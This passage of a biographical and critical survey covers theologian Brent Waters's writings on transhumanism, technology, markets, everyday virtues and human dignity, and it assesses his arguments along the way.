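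Waters likes to make the point with a story by Nathaniel Hawthorne, which he retells in the CBHD essay. Dr Rappaccini raises his daughter Beatrice on small doses of poison from his garden until no disease can harm her. By then her touch is deadly. When she falls in love with a student, Giovanni, her father secretly begins to make him poisonous too, so that she will have a companion. The lovers agree to take an antidote, but Beatrice drinks first and it kills her. Waters concludes that becoming invulnerable means losing human contact, and that the change may be impossible to reverse. But Hawthorne chose a poison that would have this effect, whereas a vaccine protects people from disease without isolating them. The story shows a danger, but critics of a particular enhancement still have to show that the enhancement poses it.

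In the essay Waters also calls transhumanism a religious movement and finds three old errors in it: nihilism, the belief that the world has no purpose except what people will; Pelagianism, the belief that human beings can perfect themselves without God's help; and Manicheism, the belief that a good spirit is imprisoned in the body. He answers all three by appealing to the Incarnation. He argues that if God became a human being with a body, the body cannot be a prison, and that if God raised Jesus bodily, God saves people as embodied creatures rather than from their bodies. He concludes that living as a body is good, and so are the limits that come with it, including death.

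The charge of Manicheism fits Moravec, who calls the body jelly, much better than de Grey, who wants to keep living bodies healthy. Waters replies that longer life is only an interim strategy until people can leave the body. That may be true of some transhumanists, but many people want another fifty healthy years without wanting to become software.

The extension to mortality is also open to question. Christians hope for a risen body that will not die, and Waters himself cites Paul's description of death as the final enemy. The Incarnation may show that bodies are good without showing that it is good for them to wear out. Waters answers best when he distinguishes immortality from eternity. Transhumanists want time that never stops, he says, while Christians await fellowship with God, which is not more of the same life. Someone with that hope does not need to defeat death by engineering. But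 the distinction does not settle whether a Christian should accept a drug that would add thirty good years.

Waters came closer to a usable rule when he told Bovey that he doubts the purpose of any technology that does not enhance love for God and neighbour. Cochlear implants satisfy this rule because they restore deaf people's fellowship with others. An anti-ageing drug might too, if people used the extra years to look after one another. Waters suspects they would not, because he thinks transhumanists want technology to avoid fellowship and to control whom they admit to their world. He offered Bovey no evidence for this sweeping claim about their motives.

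Kathleen Crane Vidmar, in a 2014 review of *This Mortal Flesh*, read the whole book as a contrast between a technological view of the body, in which an embryo is a useful cluster of cells, and an incarnational view, in which it is a neighbour who deserves respect, love and hospitality. She admired Waters for starting far from any particular controversy, though she found the collection repetitive and somewhat lacking in unity. His method has a weakness when applied to stem cells, because the doctrine of the Incarnation alone does not settle whether an embryo a few days old is already a neighbour, and many Christians who believe in the doctrine disagree about this.

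Waters developed the comparison between two religions in "Whose Salvation? Which Eschatology?", a chapter in *Transhumanism and Transcendence* (2011), which Cole-Turner edited fifteen years after *Pastoral Genetics*. Waters later adapted the chapter for *Man Reconstructed* and contributed "Willful Control and Controlling the Will" to another collection, *Religion and the New Technologies* (2017).

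### Living in a technoculture

By 2014 Waters was writing less about the desire to live for ever and more about everyday uses of technology, such as checking email. *Christian Moral Theology in the Emerging Technoculture* has the subtitle *From Posthuman Back to Human*. He uses "technoculture" to mean a culture whose technologies form its habits and hopes. He argues that no one can opt out of it, citing nomadic herders in Mongolia whose living depends on people buying cashmere in Paris and Los Angeles.

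Waters rejects the common view that technology is neutral and that its effects depend on the user. A doctor can use a computer to make a better diagnosis and a thief can use one to steal identities, but Waters argues that nobody can use a device without adapting to it. Someone who wants to go online must be where there is a connection, store and retrieve information in prescribed ways, and take the time from something else. He also rejects the opposite view, that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow, because people would not have adopted the personal computer if they had not already wanted quicker access to information.

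He thinks that both views are partly right, because the two effects feed each other. Inventors make a device that satisfies an existing desire. As it spreads, people discover unplanned uses for it, rearrange their lives around them and begin to want new things, which inventors then try to supply. Users gain control in some ways and lose it in others. They can reach anyone on earth in a moment, but they depend on networks they cannot control and on strangers they have to trust with their private information.

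Waters does not want Christians to withdraw. According to Jacob Shatzer's 2014 review of *Christian Moral Theology in the Emerging Technoculture*, Waters considers withdrawal impossible and thinks it would come dangerously close to rejecting the world that God made. Instead, he draws on three philosophers and adds what he thinks each lacks. Grant taught people to call the darkness of the age darkness, but had too little hope. Arendt saw that modern people dwell on death and neglect birth, but relied too much on Kantian reason. Albert Borgmann, an American philosopher of technology, recommended "focal practices", activities such as a shared family meal that gather people and hold their attention, but was reluctant to say what a good life is. In response, Waters proposes confession, repentance and the amendment of life, and his own focal practices are baptism, the Eucharist and the Sabbath.

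All three practices bring people together in a particular place, and for Waters this separates pilgrims from nomads. Shatzer pictures nomads as travellers at an airport, absorbed in their phones and hardly caring where they are. Pilgrims are not fully at home anywhere either, but they are going somewhere, and the places on the way matter to them. In the last part of the book, Waters applies this to the Internet, politics and economics.

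Brian Brock reviewed the book for the *Marginalia Review of Books* under the title "When the Made Remakes the Maker". Waters's publisher quotes that journal's praise for his insights into how Christian worship can steady people amid constant change and sharpen their moral judgement. Andrea Vicini, a Jesuit, reviewed the book for *Theological Studies* in 2017. Earl Waggoner, in *Themelios*, called it an impressive volume but noted that Waters criticises Grant for saying too little about Christ and then says too little himself about the Holy Spirit, who Christians believe guides them in moral decisions. The omission matters because Waters compares the moral life to "dead reckoning", the sailor's method of estimating a position from speed, time and direction, and a Christian would normally expect more guidance than that.

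Shatzer liked the book too, but he doubted that Waters had found the middle way he wanted. None of the focal practices uses advanced technology, and all require people to put it aside for a while. Waters could fairly answer that a family who put their phones away for dinner have not rejected phones, but this still leaves technology as something to take a rest from, and he says little about using it well. A housebound parishioner who can follow the Sunday service only on a screen and her pastor both need more help than this.

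## Markets, everyday life and artificial intelligence, 2015 to 2026

In *Just Capitalism* (2016), Waters argued that Christians have good reason to support markets and global trade. The subject surprised people who knew him for bioethics, though he had run a center for business and religion in Pittsburgh before coming to Garrett.

Scott Rae, who teaches ethics at Talbot School of Theology in California, asked Waters about the change on the school's podcast, Think Biblically. Waters gave two reasons. The first was his father-in-law, a businessman who, Waters tells his students, did more good for more people in a week than Waters will do in a lifetime. The second was the decades he had spent among academics who disparaged business, including some whose professorships business people had paid for. Waters held such a professorship himself, so his position is consistent, but he also has a personal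 interest in it.

Waters gave a further reason in the second part of the Think Biblically interview. Many theologians speak of a "preferential option for the poor", the duty to put poor people's needs first. He wanted to know what this meant in practice, and decided that it meant giving poor people the skills to compete in markets.

### The computer order

Waters starts his teaching on markets by asking how many students woke up that morning in a building they had built, or ate food they had grown. Few hands go up, and if someone has made her own clothes, he asks whether she grew the cotton. He says the exercise destroys "the fiction of autonomy", which he also criticised in his book on the family. As Adam Smith saw, people live well only if each specialises, so they need a way to exchange what they produce.

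Waters's main example is a computer that he orders online with a few clicks. The seller's servers may be in Vancouver, and someone in Dublin reviews the order. The parts come from six or seven countries, workers in Beijing assemble them, and a Memphis-based company flies the machine to his door. When it doesn't work, he rings a call centre in Bangalore. Although he has spoken to only one person, he has dealt with hundreds, and he and other customers have provided part of their living. He calls these people his neighbours and describes the exchange as a way of loving them.

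Rae thought many people would find this a stretch, since a neighbour is usually someone with a face and a name. Waters answered with the Swiss theologian Karl Barth's distinction between near and far neighbours. Far neighbours are often anonymous, but they are still neighbours. He added that people need near ones too, giving the example of his barber, who once let him come back and pay another day when he had no cash, which he doubts Amazon would do.

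The example shows that a purchase can benefit strangers, but it is weaker evidence that the buyer loves them, because Waters concedes that he is not conscious of these people when he clicks. He could buy the same computer from a firm that mistreats its workers and notice no difference. It would be safer to say that exchange does some of the good a loving person would want done, and that a buyer who loves his far neighbours will also care about how their employers treat them.

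Waters praises markets for letting individuals make their own choices and take responsibility for them. This is in some tension with his earlier books, where he criticised liberal theorists for treating every human association as the product of individual will. He can hold both views if choice suits the market but not the family. However, fertility clinics and egg donors also work in a market, where customers can pay for the kind of selection he deplores. Keeping the market out of the family therefore requires laws or customs that do not follow from his praise of exchange.

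### Critics on the left and the right

Some of Waters's friends on the left objected that in endorsing capitalism he had endorsed an evil system, and one of them called him Darth Vader. Others wanted the state to direct the economy, while he argued for a very limited state. He summarised his answer in an interview on Think Biblically around 2020, saying that only capitalism can lift the world's people out of dire poverty. He added that the rule of law and fair competition must order it so that more people can take part.

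Libertarians thought this condition left too much room for regulation. Waters was surprised that the harshest criticism came from supporters of Donald Trump, who wanted to protect American jobs and industries and accused him of globalism. He replied that he favours globalization, meaning open trade, and does not want nation states to disappear. In his view, a state may protect its borders and even restrict some trade, as long as its citizens understand that they may be giving up some prosperity.

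He supports globalization with some reservations. Competition produces losers, he says, and capitalist countries do a poor job of helping them compete again. He would have liked the United States to put more money into community colleges, where much of the job training happens, and less into universities. The economist Joseph Schumpeter described "creative destruction", in which new industries ruin old ones. Waters believes that such innovation creates more jobs than it destroys. His answer concerns the total number of jobs, but Rae had asked about the workers who never recover. Retraining would help some of them, but a man of sixty whose factory has closed may reasonably doubt that anyone in the next industry will hire him.

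An older Christian objection comes from Jesus, who said that a camel could pass through the eye of a needle more easily than a rich man could enter the kingdom of God. For some eighteen centuries, most Christian teachers distrusted wealth. Waters accepts the warning against loving wealth, since anything people love above God will disappoint them. But he thinks the economic part of the warning applied to a farming economy with a more or less fixed supply of food, where anyone who hoarded took bread from someone else and owed alms in return. Modern economies grow by becoming more productive, so one person's wealth need not cause another's poverty.

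Waters concludes that a widening gap between rich and poor may not matter "as long as the floor is rising". This is persuasive about a successful inventor but much less so about a landlord or a monopolist, who can still grow rich at other people's expense. The gap can also matter for reasons other than material need, such as the political influence that money buys. Waters leaves room for such reasons but says that the rich getting richer is not in itself one of them. When Rae raised the advantage that children gain from living near good schools, Waters pointed to Sweden, where parents use vouchers to choose among competing public and private schools.

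Waters believes that God entrusts wealth to people and will ask why they hoarded what they did not need. He had earlier applied this idea of stewardship to having children. Unlike preachers of the prosperity gospel, he does not regard wealth as a reward from God.

The last chapter is about climate change, which Waters compares to type 2 diabetes because both are manageable but deadly if ignored. He argues that a society has to be rich before it can be green, and that poor countries can't become rich without cheap and reliable energy, which for now means fossil fuels. He calls these fuels a bridge to renewable energy, and would rather plan for fifty years and finish in thirty than plan for ten and have to extend the bridge in a hurry. He relies on the Copenhagen Consensus, a project in which economists rank ways of spending a fixed sum on the poor. By his account, they choose projects such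 as malaria nets and electricity grids, and almost never environmental ones.

Waters is right that unreliable power does serious harm to poor people. But carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so cutting short the use of fossil fuels as a bridge would not undo the warming they had already caused. Waters also says that the poor suffer most whatever anyone decides, so by his account they would also suffer most from a decision to wait.

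### The dishes

Waters thinks markets are necessary for people to flourish but not sufficient. They supply material goods, and once people have more than they need, they can discover that they do not live by bread alone. The other things people need to flourish come from families, churches, friendships and voluntary associations, which he took up in his next book, *Common Callings and Ordinary Virtues: Christian Ethics for Everyday Life* (Baker Publishing Group, May 2022).

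Waters described the book to Rae while still writing it. He said that ordinary tasks matter partly because they form good habits. Washing the dishes is dull, but someone has to do it, and people thrive better in an orderly household. Ordinary tasks can also be "iconic", meaning that they sometimes give a glimpse of what is most important. He suspected that on the day of judgement God would care little about how people voted in 2016, but might ask a husband why he did not do the dishes for his tired wife, even though it was her turn.

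His own training had not covered such things. He told Rae that the two most valuable lessons of his early years as a campus minister were how to read a ledger, which a volunteer had to teach him, and how to choose a caterer. He used to hear ministers call this "donkey work", but he came to see the accounts as part of caring for the people who gave the money, and the food as part of hospitality.

Waters's example of the dishes also bears on Susan Moller Okin's question of whether the family is just to women. A husband who helps when it is not his turn is kind, but his kindness makes most sense if the couple already take turns, as Waters's example assumes. If the wife always washes up, praising the mundane could make an unfair arrangement sound holy. The virtues Waters praises therefore seem to depend on some of the justice Okin calls for.

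Waters has said that the nurses who looked after him during an illness changed how he thinks about bioethics. He told Chasing Leviathan that his work had become too esoteric, and that he wanted to think about embodied persons instead of writing about embodiment. He still believes, as he argued in *This Mortal Flesh*, that the body is good, but a theologian can defend the body at length without noticing that a patient nearby is lonely. Waters suspects that doctors make the same mistake when they become absorbed in medicine's more abstract problems.

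Waters continued to think about technology after this change. From 2018 he took part in *Human Flourishing in a Technological World*, a three-year project led by the theologians Jens Zimmermann and Michael Burdett. Scholars from biology, philosophy, psychiatry, theology and other fields asked what it means to be human in a technological world. Waters worked on ordinary life in relation to "disembodied bioethics", according to the project's description of a short video, reproduced in You Tube Theology's *Dr. Brent Waters on his work with Human Flourishing in a Technological World* (2020).

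### Retirement and the argument from risk

In 2016 Waters received the Paul Ramsey Award for Excellence in Bioethics, named after an American Methodist who was among the first theologians to write on medical ethics. He retired on 1 July 2022, and the trustees of Garrett-Evangelical Theological Seminary made him professor emeritus. He said he was retiring "from a job but not a calling" and planned to keep reading, thinking and writing. The seminary credits him with sixteen books as author, co-author or editor, and more than fifty journal articles. *Brent Waters, DPhil*, from the Center for Bioethics and Human Dignity, lists him as a senior fellow there. He is also a fellow of the Houston Centre for Humanity and the Common Good at Regent College in Vancouver.

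After retiring, Waters presented a new, simpler version of his case against transhumanism on Chasing Leviathan. He argued that having a body involves risk, and that transhumanists want to get rid of the body because they want a world without risk. But nobody can love without risk, since a first date may end in a broken heart, and marriage and parenthood can go wrong in worse ways. A world without risk would therefore have no love, and Waters fears that the people in it would not even want love. He does not recommend recklessness. He used to tell his doctoral students that he would never take away their right to fail, because any work that matters carries a risk of failure.

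A transhumanist would first object that few transhumanists expect to abolish every risk, and that those who want to upload their minds to a computer are proposing to take an enormous one. Most want to remove particular dangers, such as cancer and aging. Medicine has already removed many others. Parents in rich countries no longer expect several of their children to die, and few people think they love their children less than parents did in 1800.

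She could then point out that the argument uses "risk" to mean both bodily danger and the chance of being hurt by another person. Someone who could never fall ill would still face the risk that a first date may say no, and even two minds running on computers could disappoint or leave each other. For the argument to work, Waters would have to show that people who escape bodily danger will also want to escape each other. He had made much the same claim about transhumanists to Nigel Bovey in 2014, but he offered no evidence for it in either interview.

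Part of the argument holds, because some acts of love do depend on mortality. A mother who runs into a burning house gives less if a copy of her is safe elsewhere. Transhumanists have to accept that loss, but they can fairly say that they would prefer a world where fewer people need rescuing.

Waters also repeated his earlier warning that the pursuit of perfection breeds intolerance. In the interview he added that every idea of perfection is imperfect and will leave someone out. He saw hints of this intolerance in a culture he finds quick to judge and unable to forgive. PJ Wehry, the host, doubted that listeners would blame transhumanism for that and suggested the internet as the cause. Waters largely accepted this, saying that people online attack someone they cannot see. The internet is a more plausible cause, but intolerance caused by the internet is poor evidence of what the pursuit of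 perfection would do.

When asked how to present the Christian idea of a good life to a neighbour who does not share it, Waters recommended fiction. He would start with *The Lord of the Rings*, whose real hero, he says, is Sam, the servant who is steadfast day after day. In his last years of teaching he had increasingly used novels to trick students into thinking theologically. Using fiction partly answers Jennifer Baldwin's complaint that people would ignore his remedy, since those who would never read an argument from the resurrection may well admire Sam.

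### Artificial intelligence

Waters's views on artificial intelligence are poorly documented. In September 2024 he appeared on a podcast with the theologian Tripp Fuller, in an episode called "Return to Humanity & Ethical AI". *Artificial Intelligence* (Fuller, 2024) lists the episode in a series whose other guests included the economist Christopher Pissarides and Ilia Delio, who spoke about Teilhard de Chardin. The recording lasts more than an hour and a half, but no transcript appears to exist. The episode's publicity on Audible lists AI, embodiment, community and genetic engineering as topics but does not give any of Waters's conclusions about AI.

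In *On Being Human and Humane*, an essay published a few weeks after he retired, Waters (2022) argues that people are treating one another worse because they are losing sight of what a human being is. The essay does not mention AI. Waters holds that human beings are both alike and different. Those in charge who see only the likeness manage people as a mass, and ask whether a measure works but not whether it is humane. If people see only the difference, each person becomes "a self-made artifact", and no common standard remains by which to call any treatment inhumane. Waters recommends both empathy, which recognises another person as similar, and attention to what is different in that person. He takes the idea of attention from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, who thought that people learn to see others by looking at them patiently and without self-interest.

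Waters's main target is the word "diversity". He thinks it implies that people have separate origins and that someone must force them together. He prefers Augustine's view that all people descend from one set of parents, so that even bitter disputes are quarrels among relatives. But many people who use the word mean only that human beings vary and that institutions should not shut some of them out, which is compatible with Augustine's view. Waters also calls categories such as race artificial. Even if they are, people have been enslaved because of them, and anyone who wants to treat others humanely needs to notice when such categories are used to do harm.

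Waters says in the essay that he often treats another person as a projection of himself, and so as an object. A chatbot companion that users adjust to their own taste might encourage this habit, though Waters does not draw that inference.

Waters has remained active at the Houston Centre. In its recorded discussion *Human Dignity, a Conversation with Dr. Gilbert Meilaender* (2025), he joined Meilaender, Zimmermann and Quentin Genuis of St Paul's Hospital. Later, probably in 2026, the Centre announced him as a respondent at the launch of Zimmermann's book on Christian humanism. Neither event was advertised as being about AI, and no public statement by Waters on AI from 2025 or 2026 has been found.
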